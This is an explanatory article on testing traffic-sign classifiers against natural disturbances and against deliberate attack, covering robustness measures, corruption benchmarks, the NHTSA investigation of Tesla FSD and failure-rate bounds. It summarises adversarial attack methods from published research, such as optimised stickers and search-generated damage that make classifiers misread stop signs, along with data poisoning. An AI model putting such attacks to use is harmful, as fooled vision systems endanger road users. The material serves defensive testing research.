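# Testing AI systems against environmental disturbance and against deliberate attack

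## What separates a disturbance from an attack?

Robustness testing checks how AI systems handle bad inputs. An AI system learns from examples, and engineers first test it on more examples of the same kind. A system that does well on those can still fail on a foggy day or when someone is trying to make it fail. Some bad inputs come from weather, dirt, worn surfaces or electrical noise in a camera. Others come from people who alter what the camera sees because they know, or have worked out, what will mislead the software. These two sources need different kinds of test, and the results mean different things.

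A car that must recognise stop signs with a camera can use a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes. Here the inputs are images of signs, and the classes are sign types such as "stop", "yield" and "speed limit 45". The classifier has learned from labelled photographs to compute a score for every class, and it returns the class with the highest score. It processes each image as a list of numbers, three for the colour of each pixel, so even an image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers.

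Fog washes out the contrast between a stop sign's letters and its background, and years of sun fade its red. How much the fading matters depends on whether the classifier relies on colour. In the experiments for *CURE-TSR* (2017), a set of traffic-sign images under difficult conditions, severe loss of colour reduced the accuracy of colour-based methods by at least 10%, while the accuracy of methods that use only brightness held steady.

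The third sign carries a few black and white stickers, like the one Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues made for *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They collected images of a stop sign at varying distances, angles and light levels. A computer then searched for a pattern that would make a classifier label the sign "speed limit 45" in all of these views, using only a few patches of the sign and colours that a printer can reproduce. They stuck the printed pattern on a real stop sign. The classifier labelled it "speed limit 45" from all 15 camera positions, which were between 5 and 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video shot from a car driving towards the sign. It classified the sign without stickers correctly in every image. The team had built this classifier themselves, to a standard design, and had full access to its inner workings.

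All three signs have undergone a perturbation, which is any change to an input, whatever its cause. The fog and the fading are disturbances, which are changes in the input or the surroundings that come from a process not aimed at making the system fail. The stickers are an attack, an action that someone chooses because it makes the system fail or behave as they want. People can cause disturbances too. A vandal who sprays a name on a stop sign usually has no interest in the software of passing cars, in which case the paint is a disturbance. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers to resemble graffiti so that passers-by would not find them suspicious. A disturbed sign and an attacked sign can therefore look much the same in a photograph, because the difference lies in how the marks got there.

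### Two measures

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define one measure for disturbance and one for attack, both in terms of the error set, E. This set contains every input the classifier gets wrong. Each possible image is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the image has numbers, and E is a region of that space, probably an intricate one. Fog and stickers both move an image to a new point, and the classifier fails if that point lies in E.

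Let p stand for the distribution of ordinary images, for instance photographs of clean signs in good light. Let q stand for a distribution of disturbed images: draw an image from p, then apply a random corruption to it, such as a random amount of fog. Then

corruption robustness = P[x ∉ E], with x drawn at random from q

This is the probability that the classifier is right about a randomly chosen disturbed image. The other measure needs a distance d between images, for example the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. Write d(x, E) for the distance from an image x to the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong, and ε for a limit that the tester sets. Then

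adversarial robustness = P[d(x, E) > ε], with x drawn at random from p

This is the probability that a clean image lies farther than ε from the nearest error, so that no change within that limit can make the classifier misread it. An image the classifier already misreads is at distance zero and counts as a failure.

If a classifier misreads 30 of 1,000 images of signs in fog, its estimated corruption robustness for that fog is 97%. If it also misreads 20 of 1,000 clean images, and a tester finds changes within ε that cause errors on 500 of the others, its adversarial robustness is at most 48%. This is an upper bound because nobody can compute d(x, E), the distance from an image to the nearest error, exactly for a large network. Ford and colleagues used a search algorithm and took the nearest error it found, but a better search might have found a nearer one.

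Corruption robustness weights each error by how often the disturbance produces it, while adversarial robustness counts a single misclassified image within the limit as heavily as a million of them. In theory, a classifier's error set could include only one foggy image in a million and still come within ε of every clean image, which would make its corruption robustness 99.9999% and its adversarial robustness zero. The error sets of real classifiers do not take just any shape, and it takes mathematics and experiment to determine how far one number constrains the other.

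In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) describe the same distinction as one between average-case and worst-case performance. Average-case performance is measured over corruptions such as snow, blur and fog, weighted in principle by how often they occur in the world. Worst-case performance is measured over small changes they call "classifier-tailored".

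Both definitions assume, as Ford and colleagues state explicitly, that the perturbation does not change the correct answer. In light fog, the correct label for a stop sign is still "stop sign". If the fog is so thick that no driver could make out the sign, the correct answer is unclear and the definitions do not apply.

### Chance and search

An attacker looks for a classifier's weak points, while fog and the fading of road signs occur independently of them. This is the difference that matters most for testing, and an experiment on worn signs gives some idea of its size.

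Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, collected 4,529 images of traffic signs, about half of them damaged, and trained an image generator to add realistic cracks, rust, dirt and fading to a clean sign. They then used a search to find generated damage that makes a classifier err. The search starts from a random pattern of damage, tries 30 variants and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer. It then widens the range and tries again, stopping when the classifier errs or after 15 rounds. A classifier with ordinary training correctly read 90.1% of signs with real damage. On damage optimised by the search, accuracy was 4.6% on one set of signs and 1.3% on another.

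These figures come from different test images, so the gap between them is approximate. The low figures also depend on the maximum strength of the damage, which the team set at a level where the attack succeeded about 98% of the time. The damage still looked fairly natural. On a realism scale from 1 to 5, 32 volunteers gave the optimised signs an average of 3.66 and photographs of real signs 4.17.

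The search procedure can try up to 450 patterns on one sign. If each had an independent 1% chance of misleading the classifier, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁵⁰, or about 99%. The real tries are not independent, because variants of the same damage resemble one another, and a search that learns from each round does better than blind guessing. Even so, a failure that weather rarely causes can be close to certain when someone can try many times and see the results.

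A tester can tell a disturbance test from an attack test by checking whether the procedure that produced the inputs used the system's own answers to choose them. If it did, the test was a search for weaknesses. Otherwise, the test sampled from a distribution, however difficult the images were. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the underlying point that any attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. Once the attacker responds to the model, there is no fixed distribution to sample from.

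Many published tests fall between a disturbance and an attack, because the attacker searched for weaknesses in a different system from the one tested. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) tested four network designs on a German traffic sign dataset. The networks scored 96% to 99% on clean images and 50% to 67% on images with sticker patterns of the kind that Eykholt and colleagues invented. The search for those patterns had targeted another classifier, so part of the harm carried over to these networks.

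It carried over much less to cars on the market. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four car models sold in the United States, using stickers meant to stop the car from detecting a sign at all. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method, and worked every time in the other two. The team suspects that many attacks failed because these cars, once they detect a sign, store it until they have driven past. The stickers would then have to work at every moment when the camera might detect the sign. An error by a classifier therefore doesn't always make the car fail. Before a security test, testers have to decide, among other things, what an attacker can plausibly know about the target and how often they can try.

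### Murphy's computer and Satan's

Security engineers drew this distinction long before researchers tested AI systems by putting stickers on stop signs. In 1995, Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* discussed cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that, for example, let a bank's computer verify a customer's identity. Such a protocol may have only two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding errors in well-known ones. One flaw went unnoticed for twelve years, and another, in a protocol Needham had helped design, for seventeen. Anderson and Needham attributed this to the opponent, who can alter messages at will. The designer in effect has to program a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment", which they called Satan's computer. They called the ordinary kind, where things go wrong without anyone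 intending it, Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will.

In one of their cases, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while the central computer was busy at night, so it wrote each customer's PIN, in encrypted form, on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's, typed in his own PIN and took the victim's money. Years of scratches and stray magnets would hardly ever turn one valid account number into another and leave the PIN intact. A test with a thousand worn cards would have correctly shown that the machines coped well with wear, but it probably would not have exposed this flaw.

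Schneier (2001) restated the contrast for a wider readership in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*. Engineers know a good deal about how to write reliable software, which has to work despite random errors and mistakes, but secure software has to work against an intelligent and malicious adversary who keeps trying to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

The analogy with image classifiers is limited because the bank's flaw had a definite fix. The machine could include the account number in what it encrypts, as interbank standards already called for. A trained classifier has no faulty line of code to correct, and nobody can list all the inputs it gets wrong. Its designers therefore have a harder time defending against a deliberate attacker than protocol designers do.

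### What counts as an attack

The size of a change does not determine whether it is a disturbance or an attack. Much of the early research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters on purpose to make a system err, dealt with changes too small for a person to notice. This led many readers to assume that a tiny change which flips the answer must be an attack and that gross damage must be an accident. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks on sequences of images that differ only slightly from frame to frame, for instance by sliding a picture sideways one pixel at a time. No adversary chose these changes, but the networks' answers still varied to a surprising degree. A car's camera encounters such shifts all the time.

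Gilmer and colleagues use a definition under which an input is adversarial if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, regardless of how much it differs from an original image. One of their examples is people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and must get it past software that recognises copyrighted video. The streamers crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers willingly accept these large, obvious changes. Gilmer and colleagues also note that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it over. A storm can also knock the sign over, and the camera then records the same image.

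An attack can succeed without causing a classifier to make an error. If someone puts a bag over a stop sign, a classifier that finds no stop sign in the picture is correct. If someone replaces the stop sign with a genuine speed-limit sign, the classifier will correctly report a speed limit, and the car may still drive into the junction. Adversarial robustness as Ford and colleagues define it covers neither case, because the right label has changed in both.

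Security also involves more than protecting the input from manipulation. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines security as a system's resistance to harm from anyone who manipulates its components or gains illegal access to them. It treats weak robustness as only one cause of insecurity. An attacker might add doctored examples to the training data, which testers call data poisoning, and so shape the error set before the car is sold. Stealing the model doesn't change the error set, but it lets the thief search it at leisure. Eykholt and colleagues justify their full access to the classifier partly by arguing that an attacker could reconstruct a close copy from a vehicle's systems. Someone who breaks into the car's computer by conventional hacking can also overwrite the classifier's answer without going near a sign.

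Experience outside AI suggests that the ordinary routes of attack should be taken seriously. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and electricity meters in which the great majority of real security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management, and few from attacks on the cipher itself. Those surveys are three decades old and cover other kinds of machines, but even a perfect adversarial robustness score would not block any of these routes.

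### Why both subjects use the word "robustness"

In software engineering, the older meaning of "robustness" covers both disturbances and attacks. Zhang and colleagues quote a standard glossary from the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, which defines robustness as the degree to which a system works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. The definition does not specify whether the stress is deliberate. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure robustness as the drop in correctness after any kind of perturbation, with a smaller drop meaning greater robustness, and treat adversarial robustness as a popular sub-category.

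Hendrycks and Dietterich observed in 2019 that work on adversarial examples in image research had become so popular that authors often wrote "robustness" when they meant only adversarial robustness. Speech recognition researchers focused instead on street noise, wind and background chatter, which are always present, and paid less attention to sounds crafted to deceive.

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, distinguish several related uses of the word "robustness", including a training method's ability to cope with faulty training data. Some researchers had proposed the distance to the nearest error as a general score for how much to trust a single prediction. Scher and Trügler show that this distance may not be a valid guide to perturbations that arise by chance, such as measurement errors, because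 it doesn't account for how likely each perturbation is.

Another reason for the shared word is that people run the same search for different purposes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers, gives three reasons for measuring adversarial robustness: to defend against a real adversary; to estimate how badly a system could do in the real world at worst, whether or not an adversary exists; and to track how far machine perception still is from human ability. Its examples are a spam filter that must hold out against a sender who cannot inspect it, and the vision system of a self-driving car whose makers want to know its worst case. Both evaluations might use much the same algorithm and report a figure for "robustness", but they would make very different assumptions about who or what chooses the input.

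## How is a vision system tested against weather, noise and worn signs?

A disturbance test measures how often a system fails in conditions that nobody created to make it fail. For the camera that reads traffic signs, testers decide which conditions matter, obtain images of each, measure how far accuracy falls and compare the result with a limit they set in advance. Researchers have built good public benchmarks, which are shared test sets with a common scoring rule, for obtaining the images and measuring the fall in accuracy. The choice of conditions and the limit depend on where and how people will use the car.

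### From the road to a table of conditions

Testers start by writing down the operating domain, the conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and car companies, explains that this matters more for trained systems than for ordinary software because data, rather than instructions, largely determine what a trained component does. It therefore lists the quality and representativeness of data among the main challenges for certification, alongside robustness. It does not cover cybersecurity.

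"Country roads in all weathers" is too vague to test. Testers split such a phrase into dimensions and give each dimension a few values:

- weather: clear, rain, fog, snow
- light: day, dusk, night
- state of the sign: clean, faded, dirty, partly hidden
- distance: near, far

This small table has 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 96 combinations, and it still omits important factors such as the region and how rare a sign is. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled about 1.27 million images of 454 kinds of sign from many countries, including some copies that they altered to add variety. To test networks on an unfamiliar region, they excluded all images from that region, including the test dataset, from training. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, then correctly classified 95.1% of signs in a Belgian dataset and 84.6% in a Polish one. Poorer photographs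 may explain part of the lower Polish figure, but a company that sells cars in Poland needs to know about it either way. The same type of network, trained on all regions, correctly classified 92.6% of signs overall but only 83.8% of those belonging to the rarest types.

Each condition also needs grades of severity. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) describes a system for inspecting road signs and grades the damage by kind and degree. A warm tint counts as slight colour damage and a shift in hue as moderate. Raindrops on the sign are moderate, and foliage that hides much of it is severe. People can disagree about what these words mean, so testers do better to use measurable grades where possible, such as fog in which a person can see for 200, 100 or 50 metres.

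Next, testers collect or generate images for each entry in the table, and most testing programmes need to do both. Photographs show real fog and rust, but heavy fog is rare and testers cannot schedule it. Software can add each grade of fog to the same clear photograph, so that only the fog differs between versions.

Testers measure how far accuracy drops from its level on clean images. Suppose a classifier correctly reads 98% of clean signs and 92% of the same signs in moderate fog. Accuracy has dropped only six percentage points, but the share of misread signs has risen fourfold, from 2% to 8%. A report should include both accuracies because either the six-point drop or the fourfold rise can mislead on its own.

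Testers should set the pass mark before they see the results, since afterwards it is easy to find reasons why 92% is enough. They also need a separate pass mark for each condition, because an average can hide a failure. A classifier that scores 99% in eleven conditions and 60% in the twelfth averages 95.75%. International standards such as ISO/IEC 24029 help with methods of assessment, but the makers still have to justify the pass marks they choose. Ten images of a condition are too few to confirm that the classifier meets a 2% limit there.

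To estimate the overall failure rate, testers multiply the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of driving, then add up the products. If rain at night makes up 3% of driving and the classifier misreads 20% of signs there, that condition adds 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. The overall rate can be low while drivers in night rain face a serious hazard, which is another reason to keep the separate limits.

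Combinations of conditions need their own tests. At night a car's headlights supply much of the light, and raindrops scatter some of it back into the lens. Neither a rain test by day nor a dry test by night reproduces this effect. Testing all 96 combinations at several severities may be impractical, so testers can choose a subset in which every pair of values occurs at least once. For the table above, 16 combinations are enough to cover every pair. Such a set includes fog with a faded sign and dusk with a distant one, but it can miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a dirty sign at dusk in rain.

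### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

The best-known set of generated disturbances is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and wrote programs that damage an image in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which imitate effects such as poor light and faulty bits
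- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity, ranging in Hendrycks and Dietterich's words from "negligible to pulverizing", which gives 75 versions of the test set. The programs vary the damage from image to image, so each foggy image has a different fog pattern.

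A raw error rate is hard to compare across corruptions because some are harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a fixed reference network, AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Let E(s, c) be the percentage of images that the classifier gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

where A(s, c) is AlexNet's error on the same images. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better.

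In an invented example, a classifier misreads 12, 16, 22, 30 and 40% of images at the five severities of fog, a sum of 120, and AlexNet misreads 26, 32, 38, 46 and 58%, a sum of 200. The classifier's corruption error for fog is then 120/200, or 60%. If its corruption error for snow is 80%, its mean over these two corruptions is 70%. The full score is the mean over all 15 corruptions.

ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, which means that it made, on average, about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it got 76.7% of the images wrong. Its scores on individual disturbances ranged from 57% on brightness to 89% on frosted-glass blur, with 66% on fog and 78% on snow.

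A second score, the relative corruption error, separates robustness from ordinary accuracy. It subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones, then divides the result by AlexNet's. Suppose the invented classifier misreads 4% of clean images and AlexNet misreads 20%, and that fog raises their average errors to 24% and 40%. Both have lost 20 percentage points, so the classifier's relative score is 20/20, or 100%. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet in fog only because it makes fewer on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same with real networks. ResNet-50's relative score was 105.0%, so fog, blur and noise reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's, and most of the apparent progress between the two came from better accuracy on clean images.

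The list omits rain, night scenes, rust and branches in front of signs, all of which matter for a sign-reading system. It also gives each corruption equal weight, although a car in Norway will meet snow more often than one in Arizona, so users have to estimate for themselves how often each corruption occurs.

### Where models stand

Researchers have since added harder or different versions. ImageNet-C-bar uses another set of corruptions, ImageNet-3DCC accounts for scene depth, and ImageNetV2-C applies corruptions to a newly collected set of photographs. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a range of networks on ImageNet-C and these three versions. The table below gives their results before they applied their own improvement. Accuracy is for clean images, and the other columns give mCE in per cent.

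| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | C-bar | 3DCC | V2-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 | 83.1 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 84.0 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 63.5 |

Modern training, which includes stronger alteration of the training images, cut ResNet-50's error score on ImageNet-C by about ten points without changing its basic design. ConvNeXt, a later design, cut it by another thirteen. *Suppress and Diversify* lowered ConvNeXt's score to 50.7% with a training method that favours the internal signals that change least when an image is corrupted. The resulting network still makes about half as many errors on corrupted images as a network from 2012.

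Reading signs is easier than classifying ImageNet pictures, because signs are flat, standardised and designed for legibility. Zhao and colleagues defined a low-clarity test as all images in their large sign collection in which the cropped sign measures less than 30 by 30 pixels, as distant signs often do. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the full test set to 87.7% on these images. CLIP, the most accurate network tested, was first trained to match pictures with captions, and it fell from 95.3% to 93.1%. MAE fell from 91.6% to 83.3%, which doubled its share of misread signs. All 19 networks did worse on small signs, but by different amounts, which a ranking by accuracy on the full test set would not show. The test sorts images by size, so it does not measure how many more errors rain or fog would cause.

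### Training to the list

The list of 15 corruptions and the programs that produce them are public, so a team can train a network on exactly these kinds of damage and get an excellent score that is little evidence of how the network handles other kinds. Hendrycks and Dietterich recognized this risk and cited earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types.

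*AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025), which presents a method for repairing trained networks, shows how far this can go. The researchers created training images with the same 15 corruption types as the benchmark, at the middle severity, and repaired a separate copy of the network for each type. They then tested each copy on its own type at all five severities. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the benchmark with tiny images, the mCE fell from 94.2% to 30.4%, compared with 40.5% for the best rival method. Because that score combines results from 15 networks, a car using this approach would need all of them and a reliable way to recognise which corruption was present. The researchers argue that the design suits practical needs, since an engineer may want to fix one known weakness, and they report that repairing one type rarely harmed performance on the others.

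The usual safeguard is to keep some corruptions back for the final test. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on their 15 types, and to say so if they did. They supply four extra types for tuning the network: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (which imitates rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation, the nearest thing in the collection to a faded sign.

Testing on a second benchmark with different corruptions can show whether an improvement extends beyond the first. Yang and colleagues applied their method to a network trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image. The network's mCE fell from 72.8% to 68.1% on ImageNet-C but rose slightly on C-bar, from 74.8% to 75.4%. In three of their other comparisons, mCE also fell on ImageNet-C and rose on C-bar, though the rise was smaller. In these cases, some of the gain apparently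 applied only to the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

The larger gains in the table above do carry over to C-bar. Modern training improved ResNet-50 by 10.2 points on ImageNet-C and by 13.3 on C-bar, and the C-bar gain could hardly have come from fitting ImageNet-C's list of corruptions. The objection therefore applies most to small improvements and to methods that train on the test's own corruptions, and less to the broad trend.

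Training on the test conditions can be right for a particular product. If a car has to work in fog, its makers should train its camera system on fog. They should then test it on fog that was not in the training data, either from a different simulation program or, better, in photographs from new foggy days and places. They should also retest everything else, since training for one weakness can reduce accuracy elsewhere. Ford and colleagues found, for example, that adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading images, made networks worse in fog.

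### Photographs of real damage

Real images guard against errors in the simulation, but the most popular sign datasets contain little bad weather. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024), a study of sign recognition with large models, used five datasets, including the German benchmark GTSRB and the Chinese TT-100K, and notes that all five were collected in sunny weather. A 99% score on such a dataset therefore measures a classifier's accuracy only in good light.

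*Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025) uses 5,746 photographs that volunteers took of 26 kinds of sign in real streets, some fully visible and some partly hidden. The most common kind of partly hidden sign has 1,243 photographs and the rarest has seven, while one kind of fully visible sign has only one. Overall accuracy on this set would therefore mostly reflect the common signs, and the drop in accuracy from visible to hidden cannot be measured for a sign with a single fully visible photograph. The photographs are also sharp. The smallest has about 210,000 pixels, including the surroundings, whereas the distant signs in Zhao and colleagues' low-clarity test fill fewer than 900.

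*A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* shows how scarce photographs of damaged signs are. Its collection has 647 images of undamaged signs and 706 of damaged ones. The researchers took 317 of the damaged images from a public dataset, photographed 89 in Columbia, Missouri, and made the other 300 by adding damage to images with software. They use the collection to train a system that judges the condition of signs for road maintenance. It could also help test systems that read signs, provided that testers report the results for real and artificial damage separately.

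Generated images of signs give a tester more control than street photographs. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) generated 105,500 images for *Synset Signset Germany*, covering 211 German sign types with an average of 500 images each, including signs introduced in 2020. One program learned from data how dirt and wear look and added them to the signs. Another calculated the lighting from physical laws. A tester can therefore change one setting, such as the lighting, while keeping the dirt the same, and see which change makes the classifier fail. Street photographs rarely allow this, because the dirty sign in shade and the clean sign in sun are usually different signs. Sielemann and colleagues checked the realism of their images against the real German photographs in GTSRB.

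### Does success in synthetic weather carry over to real weather?

The most direct evidence comes from a related task, semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian, sign and so on. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tested many such networks in two ways, all of them trained on Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes. One test used Cityscapes images with the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, at the middle severity because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong. The other used ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar places at night and in rain, snow and fog. Both tests measured how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones.

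Then they asked whether the networks that did well on one test also did well on the other. They measured this by the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two scores rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Between the average over all synthetic corruptions and the result on real bad weather it was 0.759. The individual conditions varied a great deal:

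| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| snow | snow | 0.867 |
| frost | fog | 0.680 |
| fog | fog | 0.349 |
| brightness | night | 0.270 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. This share is about 75% for snow, 12% for fog, and 7% for brightness and night. A developer who chose the network with the best score in synthetic fog would learn very little about which network performs best in real fog.

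The results also show that how realistic a synthetic disturbance looks to people is a poor guide to how well it predicts performance in real conditions. The synthetic snow looks unlike real snow, yet it predicted performance in real snow well. Synthetic frost, which the software makes by laying a picture of ice crystals over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that synthetic frost and real fog may affect networks as similar shifts in the image.

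Agnihotri and colleagues argue from the overall correlation that researchers need not photograph real bad weather, but they also warn that the synthetic tests are not reliable for every condition. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a wider benchmark with the same comparison, treats even the weak positive correlations for fog and brightness as support for synthetic tests. The fog correlation is too weak to rely on when deciding whether to release a car that drives in fog. Correlations of this kind are useful for choosing between networks, and 0.759 is high enough to discard the worst candidates using synthetic tests alone.

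A strong correlation between networks' scores in synthetic and real fog does not establish how often the chosen network will fail. If every network scored 20 points lower in real fog than in synthetic fog, the correlation would be 1, but a pass mark based on the synthetic score would be badly wrong. To set a pass mark, testers need real images from each important condition, at least enough to measure the error in the synthetic results. Traffic-sign readers need their own comparison of synthetic and real images, because results for labelling whole street scenes may not hold for reading a small sign.

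### Tests that need no new labels

Much of what a car's camera records has no labels, but testers can still use it if they know how a change to the image should affect the classifier's answer. A stop sign in light fog is still a stop sign, so the classifier should give the same answer with and without the fog. Testers compare the two answers, so they don't need a label for the picture. Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing.

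The slowly changing image sequences with which Hendrycks and Dietterich tested the stability of networks form a benchmark on this principle, ImageNet-P, with more than 30 frames per sequence. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the classifier gives different answers:

flip probability = number of changes of answer / number of neighbouring pairs

A sequence of 31 frames has 30 neighbouring pairs, so if the answer changes three times, the flip probability is 10%. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean first one, because noisy frames do not follow from one another. A ResNet-18 network, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had a flip probability of 15.6% on sequences in which the picture changes size. At that rate, its answer would change nearly five times in 31 frames. Some of these changes would be between very similar ImageNet classes, which matters less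 than confusing "stop" with "speed limit 45".

Scher and Trügler apply the idea to single predictions. For each input, the tester describes which disturbances could plausibly affect it and how likely each one is, draws many at random, and counts how often the answer changes. The method doesn't require access to the classifier's internals and treats correct and incorrect answers alike. In their example, an insurer wants to show a rejected customer that slightly different data would have led to the same decision. Scher and Trügler limit the method to inputs with few numbers, since random sampling cannot cover all possible changes to an image. For fog on a sign, a tester can partly avoid this problem by sampling a few settings, such as density and brightness, and having software compute the pixels.

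These tests can mislead in two ways. First, a classifier that answers "stop" to every image gets a perfect stability score because its answer never changes, so stability is useful only when measured alongside accuracy on labelled images. Second, an alteration can change what the sign means. Mirroring a "turn left" sign, for example, produces "turn right". Zhao and colleagues restricted the alterations in their collection so that directions, text and numbers kept their meaning. With fog, someone has to decide at what density a person could no longer read the sign, and stop the test there.

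### Tracks, roads and crashes

A track test covers the whole car, including the lens, the wiper, the software that tracks a sign from frame to frame and the warning to the driver, whereas an image test covers only the classifier. Engineers can drive the same car past the same sign many times, in dry air and then in artificial rain or fog, and compare the distance at which it reads the sign correctly with the distance it needs. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres per second, so a system that needs four seconds to respond has to read the sign from at least 111 metres away. An image test that counts correct answers at any distance would not reveal a system that reads every sign correctly but too late.

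Road trials add conditions that engineers did not think of, but those conditions depend on the weather, and not all trials aim to measure failures. Zhao and colleagues ran an on-road case study to illustrate how recognised signs can be placed on a map, not to measure failures in rain. In tests by Wang and colleagues, stickers failed to mislead most cars on the market, which shows that a car can behave quite differently from a classifier on its own.

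Crash investigations also provide evidence once a system is on sale. An important current case concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires the driver to stay attentive. FSD is meant to detect when its cameras can no longer see well and warn the driver appropriately. On 17 October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of an alleged failure to do so. NHTSA's record lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

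In March 2026 the regulator moved the case up to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that often precedes a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. According to its opening record, it will assess whether the system detects reduced visibility and alerts the driver in time to respond, and will examine Tesla's changes to the function (NHTSA, 2026). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes findings that, in the crashes investigators reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. When investigators reviewed Tesla's responses, they found further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Jalopnik, the update that Tesla released after the fatal crash would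 have affected only three of the nine.

In the latest official record, a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked Tesla for more information on the same potential failure. The investigation has established a pattern that worries the regulator, but the letter contains no final finding of a defect.

A camera system has to read the road in fog up to some density, and recognise when the fog is too dense for it to do so. Most image benchmarks leave out the second requirement. At each severity, testers should therefore record how often the system errs, whether it warns the driver, and how early. At 100 km/h, a warning five seconds before a hazard leaves the driver about 139 metres, and a warning one second before leaves 28. A system that has mediocre accuracy in dense fog but warns early may be safer than a more accurate one that warns late or not at all.

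The nine crashes can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody has published how many miles these cars drove with FSD on in glare, fog or dust. The true number of crashes may also be higher, because the regulator believes that limits Tesla described in its data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. Individual crashes can be hard to classify too. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on a closed Californian freeway on 13 October 2026. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed that the system was active or that poor visibility played a part.

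## How much testing shows that failure is rare enough?

A count of failures means little unless testers know how many cases it came from. The failure rate is the share of cases from a stated distribution in which the system fails, such as the share of stop signs in moderate fog that a classifier misreads. Testers can only estimate this rate from a sample, and a good system may not fail at all in that sample. This doesn't prove that the rate is zero, but it limits how high the rate can plausibly be.

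### The bound from a clean test

Suppose a classifier misreads each foggy image with probability p, independently of the others. It then reads all of n images correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

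p ≈ 3/n

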